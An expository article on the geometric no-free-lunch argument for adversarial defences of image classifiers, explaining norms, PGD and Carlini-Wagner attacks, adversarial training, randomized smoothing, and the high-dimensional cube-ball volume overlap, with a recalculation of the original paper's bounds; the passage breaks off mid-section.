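# The no-free-lunch argument for adversarial defences: what follows if adversarial examples are spread uniformly over the perturbation set

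## Background: perturbation sets, attacks and two kinds of guarantee

*Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, by Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), gives a geometric no-free-lunch argument about adversarial defences for image classifiers. It concludes that if the harmful changes to an image are spread evenly over the set of allowed changes, then in a space with many dimensions, a perfect defence against one class of small changes has practically no chance of protecting against another. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption of even spread, and assessing it requires some terminology.

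A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Araujo and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An image is therefore a point in a space of d = 3072 dimensions, and changing the image moves it to a different point.

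In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, for every network they studied, changes that people could hardly see made it misclassify images it had got right. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none correct. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that gets the wrong output.

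Proofs need a precise definition of a "hardly visible" change, so theorists use a set of allowed changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines, for each image x, a perturbation set S of changes that the attacker may make. An adversarial example is an image x + δ, with δ in S, that the classifier gets wrong.

### Measuring a small change

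Perturbation sets are usually defined by a norm, which gives the overall size of a list of changes as a single number. For example, suppose an attacker changes the pixel values of a four-pixel greyscale image from 0.50, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.60 to 0.52, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.60. The changes are +0.02, −0.04, +0.04 and 0.

The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, which is 0.04 here. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, which is √(0.0004 + 0.0016 + 0.0016) = 0.06. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.10. Here is the same perturbation beside two others.

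| Changes to the four pixels | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02, −0.04, +0.04, 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| +0.03, +0.03, +0.03, +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| +0.06, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All three have the same l2 norm. But an attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.03 could use only the second, and one with an l1 limit of 0.10 could use only the first and third.

The perturbations whose norm is at most a given radius ε form a ball. The l2 ball is round, while the l-infinity ball is a cube, because each coordinate may take any value between −ε and +ε. For CIFAR-10, Araujo and colleagues set the l-infinity radius at 0.031 and the l2 radius at 0.83, which gives the two balls about the same volume. Neither ball contains the other. An l-infinity attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image by 0.031, about 8 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale, which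 gives a perturbation of l2 norm 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.72, about twice the l2 limit. An l2 attacker may change a single colour value by 0.83, about 212 steps, which is far outside the cube.

Neither number measures visibility directly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the case for l-infinity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision, however many pixels they affect. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used l2. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for l2, l-infinity and the number of altered pixels. They declined to call any of the three best, writing, "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity."

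Attacks differ in their norm largely because nobody knows how to write down the set of invisible changes, so their designers chose different stand-ins for it. Changes of the same size in a norm can look very different. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an l2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8. A change that people barely notice, such as a slight rotation, can also be very large in these norms. For this reason, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) treat small rotations and shifts as a separate perturbation set in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

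### Two attacks

Both attacks that matter for the argument need access to the classifier's internals. They use the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label.

In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker picks a random point in a ball of fixed radius around the image, computes the gradient there and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, the attacker projects the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point. The attacker then repeats the gradient step and projection, 20 times in the experiments of Araujo and colleagues. The projection depends on the norm. For the first perturbation in the table and a radius of 0.03, the l-infinity projection trims each change separately and gives +0.02, −0.03, +0.03 and 0. The l2 projection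 halves the whole vector, giving +0.01, −0.02, +0.02 and 0.

PGD tends to use its whole perturbation budget, since a larger perturbation usually means a higher loss. Araujo and colleagues remark in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020), a later rewrite of their paper, that PGD attacks reach the limit and so end up in a very small part of the ball.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its l2 form, the attacker picks a wrong label as the target and writes down a quantity to minimise:

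(length of the perturbation)² + c × (score of the best other label − score of the target label)

The bracket on the right is set to zero once the target label has the highest score, so after that only shortening the perturbation lowers the total. A change of variable keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The attacker minimises the total by gradient descent, repeating the process with different values of c to find the smallest one that still changes the label. If c is too small, the attack often fails because the length term dominates, while too large a value produces a longer perturbation than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the method, they tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

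This procedure does not use a radius, so an evaluator has to measure the perturbation's l2 norm afterwards to check whether the attack falls within the ball of radius 0.83.

### Adversarial training and noise

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on adversarial examples that they generate against it as they go. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem. With θ for the classifier's weights and L for the loss, the task is

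min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that maximises the loss, and the outer minimum trains the network on the altered images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch, and the developers then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered batch. An early CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

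Goodfellow and colleagues found that training an MNIST network on approximate worst cases from the l-infinity ball protected it far better than training on random points from the same ball. A one-step gradient attack fooled a network with no defence 89.4% of the time, one trained on images with uniform random noise 90.4% of the time, and one trained on adversarial examples 17.9% of the time. They explain that random noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so it usually doesn't make an image harder to classify.

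In noise injection, the classifier adds a fresh random vector each time it processes an image, so its answer is random too. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for suitable noise, two nearby images get similar label probabilities, and derived from this an upper bound on how much accuracy an attacker can destroy. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25, the value Araujo and colleagues used, and an l2 radius of 0.83, this bound allows a loss of more than 99 percentage points, so it rules out almost nothing.

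Randomised smoothing uses the noisy classifier as raw material for a new one. The new classifier labels many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues showed that this vote comes with a proof. Suppose the leading label wins with probability p, above one half, when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then no perturbation of l2 length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

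can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, every copy that already gets a different label lies on the side the cloud moves towards, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even then, the leading label keeps its majority as long as the shift is shorter than R. To certify a radius of 0.83, the leading label needs about 95% of the vote with σ = 0.5 and about 99.95% with σ = 0.25.

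Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, with a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

### Certified and empirical robustness

A certified guarantee is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the classifier's answer on a given image. Smoothing provides this guarantee with at most a 0.1% chance of error. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within an l2 radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a classifier that got 67% right without any attack.

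Empirical robustness is accuracy against particular attacks, so a better attack can lower it. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it on every image.

Adversarial training is an empirical defence, although its formula looks like a guarantee. If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the loss were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, which is decent evidence that it comes close to the true maximum. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

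Certificates have a different limit, because each covers only its stated set. If a smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.83, the proof does not apply to a perturbation of length 0.9, though the answer may still be correct. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the best possible, in the sense that for any longer perturbation *some* classifier with the same vote shares would fail. For a linear classifier with two labels, some perturbation just past the radius does flip the answer, but for a deep network the vote shares alone do not determine whether one does.

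"Not guaranteed" therefore means that no proof covers the case, while "not protected" means that the classifier fails under attack. A classifier that fails under attack cannot have a valid guarantee, but it may withstand attack even where no proof covers it. This distinction matters for the no-free-lunch argument.

### The argument and its origin

Alexandre Araujo, Laurent Meunier, Rafael Pinot and Benjamin Negrevergne, all at Université Paris-Dauphine, set out the argument in the 13 February 2020 revision of their preprint, which first went online on 25 March 2019. They repeated the argument in the December 2020 rewrite.

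Suppose a classifier has an ideal defence against l-infinity perturbations, so that nothing inside the cube of radius 0.031 can fool it. If an attacker instead uses l2 perturbations of length up to 0.83, the defence guarantees protection only if the perturbation also falls inside the cube. If adversarial examples are spread uniformly over the l2 ball, the probability of this is the share of the ball's volume that lies inside the cube. When the ball and the cube have equal volume, this share shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Araujo and colleagues conclude that, under the uniformity assumption, a perfect defence against l-infinity attacks in a high-dimensional space would have "a null probability" of protecting against l2 attacks, and vice versa.

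They knew that the premise was an idealisation. They wrote that existing defences do not necessarily assume a uniform distribution, and they used experiments to argue that the real distribution makes defence no easier. But PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both search for their perturbations rather than drawing them at random from a ball. This raises the question of how much of the conclusion comes from the shapes of the two balls, and how much from the assumption that adversarial examples are spread evenly inside them.

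## The volume argument, step by step

It makes sense to take the shapes first, because the theorem behind the argument is only about them. Theorem 1 of Araujo and colleagues involves no classifier, no image and no attack. It compares two solids in d dimensions with the same centre: an l2 ball B₂ and a cube B∞, which is the l-infinity ball. For each d, the radii are such that the two solids have the same volume. The theorem is that

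volume(B₂ ∩ B∞) / volume(B∞) → 0 as d → ∞

The ratio is the overlap, the share of the cube that also lies in the ball. Because the cube and ball have equal volumes, it is also the share of the ball that lies in the cube, so the same number applies to an l2 attacker facing an l-infinity defence and to the reverse case. If the radii made the volumes unequal, the two shares would differ.

Low-dimensional examples make the theorem look wrong. A square of side 2 and a circle of the same area and centre, with radius 1.128, share 91% of their area, because the circle extends only a little past each side and misses only a little of each corner. A cube and a ball of equal volume still share 84%. The proof has to show how this large overlap disappears as the dimension grows.

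### The proof

Scaling both solids by the same factor leaves the ratio alone, so let the cube have radius 1, meaning that each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Its volume is 2^d. The ball's volume comes from a formula that goes back to Dirichlet, as Prochno, Thäle and Turchi (2018), in *Geometry of ℓₚⁿ-balls*, note in their survey. For an l2 ball of radius r it is (r√π)^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For even d, Γ(d/2 + 1) is simply the factorial of d/2. Setting the two volumes equal and solving for r gives the equal-volume radius

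r₂(d) = (2/√π) × Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d)

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3072, the l2 ball with the same volume as an l∞ cube of radius 1 has a radius of 26.86. Multiplying by the cube's actual radius of 0.031 gives 0.833, which is where the l2 radius of 0.83 comes from.

The next step is to see how r₂ grows. Stirling's formula approximates the factorial of a large number n by √(2πn) × (n/e)^n. After taking the d-th root, the square-root factor hardly matters and the rest gives

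r₂(d) ≈ √(2/(πe)) × √d ≈ 0.484 √d

The cube's corners are at distance √d from the centre, and the middles of its faces are at distance 1. So in high dimensions the ball sticks out a long way through the faces but reaches less than halfway to the corners.

That alone does not settle how much volume they share, because the far corners could hold very little of the cube. To find out, Araujo and colleagues turn the volume into a probability. Pick a point at random from the cube, with every region as likely as its volume. The overlap is the probability that the point also falls in the ball, meaning that its squared length is at most r₂²:

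overlap = P(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² ≤ r₂²)

This helps because the coordinates of a random point in a cube are independent draws from the interval between −1 and 1. The squared length is therefore a sum of d independent terms, and probability theory has many results about such sums. *Comment on "Sum of squares of uniform random variables" by I. Weissman* (2018) uses the same identity and traces the underlying question, how much volume a concentric cube and ball share, to a problem that Liqun Xu posed in *SIAM Review*, with solutions printed in 1997.

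The square of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 averages 1/3. The squared length of a random point in the cube therefore averages d/3, or about 0.333d, while the ball contains only points with a squared length up to about 0.234d. On CIFAR-10 the average is 1024, the limit is 722, and the standard deviation of the squared length is 16.5. A random point's squared length would therefore have to be more than 18 standard deviations below average for the point to land in the ball.

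The last step makes "very unlikely" precise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent terms strays from its average. If each of d terms lies between 0 and 1, the sum falls short of its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/d). Here the shortfall is t = d/3 − r₂². Araujo and colleagues leave out the 2 and write

overlap ≤ exp(−(r₂² − d/3)² / d)

With the Stirling approximation for r₂, the exponent is roughly −(2/(πe) − 1/3)² × d, or −0.0098d. The bound shrinks exponentially as d grows, which proves the theorem.

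The bound still holds without the 2, but it is weaker. *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the same random point, keeps the 2, and concludes that most of the cube's volume lies close to the sphere of radius √(d/3).

Textbooks often say that most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is in its corners. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), for example, states this as a fact, and its proof ends by placing most of the volume at a distance of order √d from the centre. The word "corners" is slightly misleading, because most of the volume is outside the ball but well short of the actual corners. In units of the cube's radius, a typical point of the CIFAR-10 cube is 32 from the centre, while the ball ends at 26.9 and the corners are at 55.4.

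The "null" probability is never exactly zero, because both solids contain the whole l2 ball of radius 1. It becomes extremely small as the dimension grows, but the limit doesn't give its size in 3,072 dimensions. Araujo and colleagues provide a table that does.

### The table does not follow from the proof

The table lists bounds on the overlap of 98% for two dimensions and, for the dimensions of three image datasets, 10⁻¹⁴⁴ (MNIST), 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ (CIFAR-10) and 10⁻²⁸⁹⁴⁶ (ImageNet). Putting d into the final inequality doesn't give these values. For CIFAR-10, r₂² is 721.6 and d/3 is 1024. Squaring the difference and dividing by 3072 gives 29.8, so the bound is e^(−29.8), or about 10⁻¹³. For MNIST the inequality gives about 10⁻³.

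In the earlier version of the paper, Araujo and colleagues printed the same table, but their final line had 2/3 where the later version has 1/3. The 2/3 probably came from a mistake in averaging x². Integrating x² from −1 to 1 gives 2/3, which still has to be divided by the interval's length of 2. But this mistake alone doesn't explain the table, because the inequality with 2/3 gives about 10⁻²⁴⁹ for CIFAR-10.

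If the formula mistakenly uses r₂ instead of its square, as well as the 2/3, the exponent for CIFAR-10 becomes (26.86 − 2048)²/3072 ≈ 1330, and e^(−1330) is about 10^(−577.5). The same formula gives 10^(−143.5) for MNIST, 10^(−28946) for ImageNet and 0.98 for two dimensions. All four results match the printed values after rounding, so the table almost certainly came from these two mistakes. Araujo and colleagues corrected the 2/3 in the later version but left the table unchanged.

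Araujo's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, reprinted the theorem with the bounds changed again, to e^(−7.344) for MNIST, e^(−29.76) for CIFAR-10 and e^(−1478.71) for ImageNet. These do follow from the inequality. Restoring the missing 2 would double the exponents and improve the CIFAR-10 bound from about 10⁻¹³ to about 10⁻²⁶.

All of these are upper limits, and the true overlap could be far below them, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each term lies between 0 and 1 and ignores how the terms are distributed within that range. An alternative is to treat the sum as normally distributed, but Prochno and colleagues warn that such estimates can be quite imprecise far from the average, and this one would be made eighteen standard deviations away.

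Large-deviation theory is the right tool for rare events of this kind. Its basic result, Cramér's theorem, gives the rate at which the probability shrinks with each added term. Kaufmann (2021), in *Sharp Asymptotics for q-Norms of Random Vectors in High-Dimensional ℓₚⁿ-Balls*, points out that this rate alone determines the probability only on a logarithmic scale. A usable estimate at a particular dimension also requires the factor in front of the exponential, which Bahadur and Ranga Rao derived for averages of independent terms.

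For CIFAR-10 the calculation goes like this. Suppose the coordinates came from a distribution that favours small values, with weight e^(−s·x²) in place of equal weight. As s rises, the average of x² falls, and at s ≈ 1.28 it reaches 0.2349, which is the most the ball allows per coordinate. The cost of this shift is a factor of e^(−I) per coordinate, where

I = −0.2349 × s − ln( ∫₀¹ e^(−s·x²) dx ) ≈ 0.0596

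Over 3,072 coordinates this comes to e^(−183), or between 10⁻⁷⁹ and 10⁻⁸⁰. The factor in front is roughly 1/45, which brings the overlap to about 10⁻⁸¹. The normal approximation gives about 10⁻⁷⁴, which is seven orders of magnitude too high.

The table below gives the results of the same calculation for all three image collections and the exact area for two dimensions. It also gives the thesis figures as powers of ten for comparison.

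| Dimensions | Overlap (calculated) | Bound printed by Araujo and colleagues | Bound in the thesis by Araujo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁴⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 10⁻³⁹⁵⁷ | 10⁻²⁸⁹⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁶⁴² |

An upper bound must be at least as large as the quantity it bounds. The 2020 figures for the image collections are far too small, so they are false. The thesis figures for the image collections are large enough, but its two-dimensional figure of 83% is below the true 91%. This use of Hoeffding's inequality requires the ball's squared radius, r₂², to be less than the average squared length of a point in the cube, d/3. In two dimensions, r₂² is 1.27 and the average is only 0.67. The thesis says this step requires a "sufficiently large" d, and the condition holds from ten dimensions on.

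The overlap also drops to half at roughly ten dimensions. At 100 dimensions it is about 0.16%. Eventually, every 38 or so extra dimensions cut it by another factor of ten.

The mistake hardly matters for the argument about defences. The limit in the theorem is correct, and whether a probability is 10⁻⁸¹ or 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ should not change anyone's view of adversarial robustness. But anyone quoting a number for CIFAR-10 should not take it from the 2020 table.

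### A sharp threshold

Theorem 1 applies only to balls of equal volume. Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger had already dealt with the general case in 1991. They studied how much of one ball a second ball covers as the second grows, and found that in high dimensions the covered fraction jumps from almost none to almost all at a single critical size.

Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle (2017) restate the result in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for Random Vectors in ℓₚⁿ-Balls*. They scale both solids to volume 1, then enlarge the second by a factor t. As the dimension grows, the share of the first that lies inside the second tends to 0 if t is below a critical value, 1/2 if t equals it, and 1 if t is above it. The critical value depends only on the two norms. If the first solid is a cube and the second is an l2 ball, it is √(πe/6), about 1.193.

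The number follows from the proof above. Nearly all of the cube's volume lies at a distance of about √(d/3) from the centre, while the ball of equal volume has a radius of about √(2d/(πe)). Dividing the first by the second gives √(πe/6). A ball that stops short of the thin shell at √(d/3) contains almost none of the cube's volume, and a ball that extends past it contains almost all. Frühwirth and Prochno (2024), in *Sharp concentration phenomena in high-dimensional Orlicz balls*, describe the threshold as essentially an application of the law of large numbers, which says that an average of many independent terms is usually close to its expected value.

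The shell is thin. Kabluchko and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the length of a random point. For the cube, it implies that the standard deviation of the length stays at about 0.26 of the cube's radius, however high the dimension. A random point has length 32 in the CIFAR-10 cube and 224 at ImageNet's dimension, give or take 0.26 in both cases. The transition therefore gets narrower as a proportion of the length as the dimension grows.

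In the units of the running example, the typical length on CIFAR-10 is 32 × 0.031 = 0.992, and the standard deviation is 0.008. An l2 ball of radius 0.97 contains about 0.3% of the cube, one of radius 0.992 contains half, and one of radius 1.01 contains about 99%.

That is awkward for an argument that relies on the overlap being close to zero. Increasing the l2 radius by about a fifth, from 0.83 to 1.01, raises the share of the cube that the ball covers from practically nothing to nearly all. The ball would still leave out the cube's corners, which are at an l2 distance of 1.72. The corners hold almost none of the volume, so they barely affect a calculation based on volume, but they may well matter to an attacker.

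### What the radii decide

The threshold also separates the two directions of the argument. As the ball grows, it covers a larger fraction of the cube, but the cube fills a smaller fraction of the ball because the ball's volume grows faster than the overlap. At radius 1.01, the ball contains nearly the whole cube but has about 10²⁵⁷ times its volume, so the cube fills almost none of the ball.

Shrinking the l2 ball until it fits mostly inside the cube shows the reverse effect. Whether a random point in the ball also lies in the cube depends on its largest coordinate, because a single coordinate above 0.031 puts the point outside. In a ball of radius 0.83, a typical coordinate is about 0.83/√3072 = 0.015, but each coordinate behaves much like a draw from a bell curve, and the largest of the 3,072 is usually around 0.055. The ball would have to shrink to a radius of about 0.47 before half of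 its volume lay within the cube.

The next table keeps the cube's radius at 0.031 and varies the l2 radius. All of the figures are calculations for d = 3072.

| l2 radius | Share of the cube inside the ball | Share of the ball inside the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 10⁻¹⁰⁸² | 99% |
| 0.50 | 10⁻⁶⁸¹ | 16% |
| 0.833 (equal volume) | 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁸¹ |
| 0.992 | 50% | 10⁻²³⁴ |
| 1.01 | 99% | 10⁻²⁵⁷ |
| 1.72 | 100% | 10⁻⁹⁶⁸ |

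The last column is relevant to the claim that an l-infinity defence does not protect against l2 attacks. The share of the l2 ball inside the cube is effectively zero at an l2 radius of 0.83, but it is about one in six at 0.50 and nearly the whole ball at 0.37. The middle column is relevant to the reverse claim, that an l2 defence does not protect against l-infinity attacks, and there larger l2 radii are the problem for the argument.

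As the l2 radius grows, the middle column rises and the last column falls, and they meet where the volumes are equal. The equal-volume radius therefore minimises the larger of the two shares, which makes it the most favourable choice for a no-free-lunch result meant to hold in both directions. Araujo and colleagues give other reasons for choosing it. They wanted to compare attacks "of similar strength", and they add that radii of about 0.03 and 0.8 are the largest that avoid visible changes to the image.

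Equal volume is also only one way to match two attackers. One could just as reasonably set the l2 budget to the length of a typical perturbation in the cube, 0.992, and the ball would then contain half of the cube. With a budget equal to the length of the longest perturbation, 1.72, the ball would contain the whole cube. But the thesis describes 0.83 as slightly above the l2 radii in earlier publications, and a smaller radius puts a larger share of the ball inside the cube.

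The result does not need exactly equal volumes. On CIFAR-10 both shares stay below 1% for l2 radii from about 0.54 to 0.97. This tolerance matters because volume is extremely sensitive to the radius in so many dimensions. Rounding the exact equal-volume radius of 0.8327 down to 0.83 shrinks the ball's volume by a factor of about 26,000. That factor is negligible next to 10⁻⁸¹, but it suggests that volume is a poor measure of an attacker's strength. The rounding removes more than 99.99% of the allowed perturbations by volume, yet the attacker can still use every one of them scaled down to 99.7% of its original size.

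The lower end of that range also shifts with the dimension. On CIFAR-10, half of the l2 ball's volume lies inside the cube when the ball's radius is about 56% of the equal-volume radius. At ImageNet's dimension the figure is about 45%, because the largest coordinate of a point in the ball tends to grow relative to a typical one as the dimension increases. *On the volume of the intersection of two Lₚⁿ balls*, by Schechtman and Zinn, shows that the largest coordinate exceeds a typical one by a factor of order √(log d). This factor grows very slowly but without limit, so there is no fixed critical ratio in this direction. At any fixed ratio of the l2 radius to the equal-volume radius, almost all of the ball eventually lies outside the cube, though this may take a great many dimensions.

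### Other pairs of norms

Araujo and colleagues say in a footnote that their theorem "can easily be extended to any two balls with different norms". The theorem does extend, but proving it takes more work than "easily" suggests.

The proof is easy to extend when one of the two solids is a cube, because the coordinates of a random point in the cube are independent, whatever norm defines the other ball. *Approximating the distribution of the Lq-norm of a random point* (2023) expresses the share of a cube that an lq ball covers as a probability about the sum of the terms |xᵢ|^q, where q = 2 gives the l2 norm and q = 1 gives the l1 norm. For the l1 norm, each term averages 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the rest of the proof works with different constants.

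The coordinates of a random point in an l1 or l2 ball are not independent. In an l2 ball, one large coordinate leaves less room for the others. Schechtman and Zinn, and independently Rachev and Rüschendorf, found a way to generate such points from independent values. For an l2 ball, the method draws d independent values from a bell curve and divides each by the length of the vector they form, which gives a random direction. It then multiplies the result by a random factor slightly below 1 to move the point inside the surface. For a general lp norm, the same method works with values drawn from a density proportional to e^(−|x|^p / p). Only the division makes the coordinates dependent, and in high dimensions the divisor is nearly constant, so the law of large numbers applies as before.

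The formula of Kabluchko and colleagues gives the critical factor for each pair:

| Solid to cover | Covering ball | Critical enlargement beyond equal volume |
|---|---|---|
| cube | l2 | √(πe/6) ≈ 1.19 |
| cube | l1 | e/2 ≈ 1.36 |
| l1 ball | l2 | √(π/e) ≈ 1.08 |
| l2 ball | l1 | 2√e/π ≈ 1.05 |

Every threshold factor is above 1, which is enough for the no-free-lunch theorem. Equal volume means a factor of 1, so the overlap tends to zero. The formula does not allow a cube as the covering ball, because the largest coordinate grows slowly. But at equal volume the overlap is the same fraction of both solids, so we can always treat the cube as the solid being covered.

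The factors have to exceed 1. They cannot be below 1, because a ball that contains nearly all of another cannot have much less volume than it. The value 1 is also excluded because of the distribution from which the recipe draws the coordinates. Among all distributions with the same average of |x|^q, exactly one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out, and it is the one that belongs to the q-ball. Coordinates from any other ball follow a different distribution and so fill less space than the q-ball contains. The difference per coordinate may be slight, but it compounds over all d of them. When d = 3072, an l1 ball that is 5% wider than its equal-volume radius, just enough to start covering an l2 ball, already has about 10⁶⁵ times the l2 ball's volume.

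Kabluchko and Prochno (2020), in *The maximum entropy principle and volumetric properties of Orlicz balls*, use this entropy principle to go beyond norms. An Orlicz ball is the set of points for which V(x₁) + … + V(x_d) is at most a fixed bound, where V is a convex function that measures the size of a change to one coordinate. Choosing V(x) = x² gives an ordinary l2 ball, but V(x) could also be x² + x⁴. The fraction of volume that two such balls share again jumps at a critical size, where Frühwirth and Prochno prove that it tends to one half.

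Each of these sets limits the changes to individual colour values, either by capping a sum with one term per value or, for the cube, by capping each change separately. Small rotations and shifts of an image instead move many pixels together. They form a set with only a few dimensions, which has no volume in the 3,072-dimensional space, so we can't compare volumes to find out how much a defence against one kind of change protects against the other.

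## Three meanings of "uniformly distributed" and what follows from each

The overlap is a fraction of volume, but whether a defence works depends on where the classifier makes mistakes. Araujo and colleagues connect the two with one condition, "if adversarial examples were uniformly distributed in a high-dimensional space", which doesn't specify what is random. It might be the attacker's choice of perturbation, the positions of the harmful perturbations, or the direction of the decision boundary, which is the surface where the classifier's answer changes. With the same CIFAR-10 radii, these three interpretations give different results, and a random boundary direction reverses the conclusion.

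### The attacker draws at random

The most literal way to turn a volume into a probability is to assume the attacker draws a perturbation at random from the l2 ball of radius 0.83. Araujo and colleagues come close to this when they describe the overlap as a "probability of sampling at the intersection". Almost every draw lands outside the cube of radius 0.031, so a certificate for the cube covers almost none of them.

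But most of these draws are harmless anyway. Suppose an undefended classifier's decision boundary is flat near the image and only 0.1 away. An attacker who knows the right direction needs 12% of the l2 budget to cross it. A random draw crosses only if it lands in the cap, the slice of the ball beyond the boundary. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on the cap's share of the ball's volume.

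The bound follows from Pythagoras. Let r be the ball's radius and h the distance to the boundary. The rim of the cap is √(r² − h²) from the boundary point nearest the image, and the rest of the cap is no further from that point. The cap therefore fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(r² − h²). Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so

probability of crossing ≤ ½ × (1 − h²/r²)^(d/2)

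With r = 0.83 and h = 0.1, the smaller ball has a radius of 0.824, only 0.7% less than 0.83, but over 3,072 dimensions this difference lowers the bound to about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. The exact probability is about 10⁻¹¹, so an attacker would need roughly a hundred billion random draws to fool this undefended classifier once. The distance a draw moves the image in any fixed direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.015, which puts the boundary nearly seven standard deviations away.

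A perfect l-infinity defence keeps the decision boundary outside the cube, so the boundary is at least 0.031 from the image. If a flat boundary is exactly that close, about 2% of random draws from the l2 ball cross it. The other 98% are harmless, although the defence's certificate covers only about one draw in 10⁸¹. For most draws to fool the classifier, it would have to be wrong almost everywhere outside the cube, and it would then also fail on ordinary noise.

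Real networks behave roughly like this. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, with the maximum length set to a multiple of the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation they had found. At least one of the 2,000 draws fooled the network on 0.17% of the images when the maximum was twice that length, 2.6% when it was five times, and 41% when it was ten times.

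The flat-boundary calculation gives 41% only at about 16 times the adversarial length. Either the real boundaries bend towards the image in places, or the attack missed some shorter perturbations. Still, random noise has to be many times larger than a well-chosen perturbation. Similarly, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise.

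This gap depends on the image being some way from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also construct a case where the typical distance shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, so random noise has a constant chance of success. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary would have to be about 0.015 from the image for one random draw in six to cross it.

If the attacker draws perturbations at random, the volume argument is right about the certificate but wrong about the protection. Robustness to random noise can be a goal in its own right, but PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack do not draw perturbations at random.

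### Harmful points scattered evenly

Suppose instead that the harmful perturbations are isolated points, scattered independently and evenly through the l2 ball, and that the attacker finds one whenever one exists. Let N be the average number of such points per image and v the fraction of the ball's volume that lies inside the l-infinity cube. A perfect l-infinity defence removes the points inside the cube, leaving N(1 − v) on average.

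For points scattered this way, the chance that a region contains none is e^(−m), where m is the average number it contains. The chance that at least one harmful point survives the defence is therefore

1 − e^(−N(1 − v))

Without the defence it would be 1 − e^(−N). Because the overlap is about 10⁻⁸¹, the two values are practically equal. The table also includes the smaller l2 balls from the volume calculations, which have more of their volume inside the cube.

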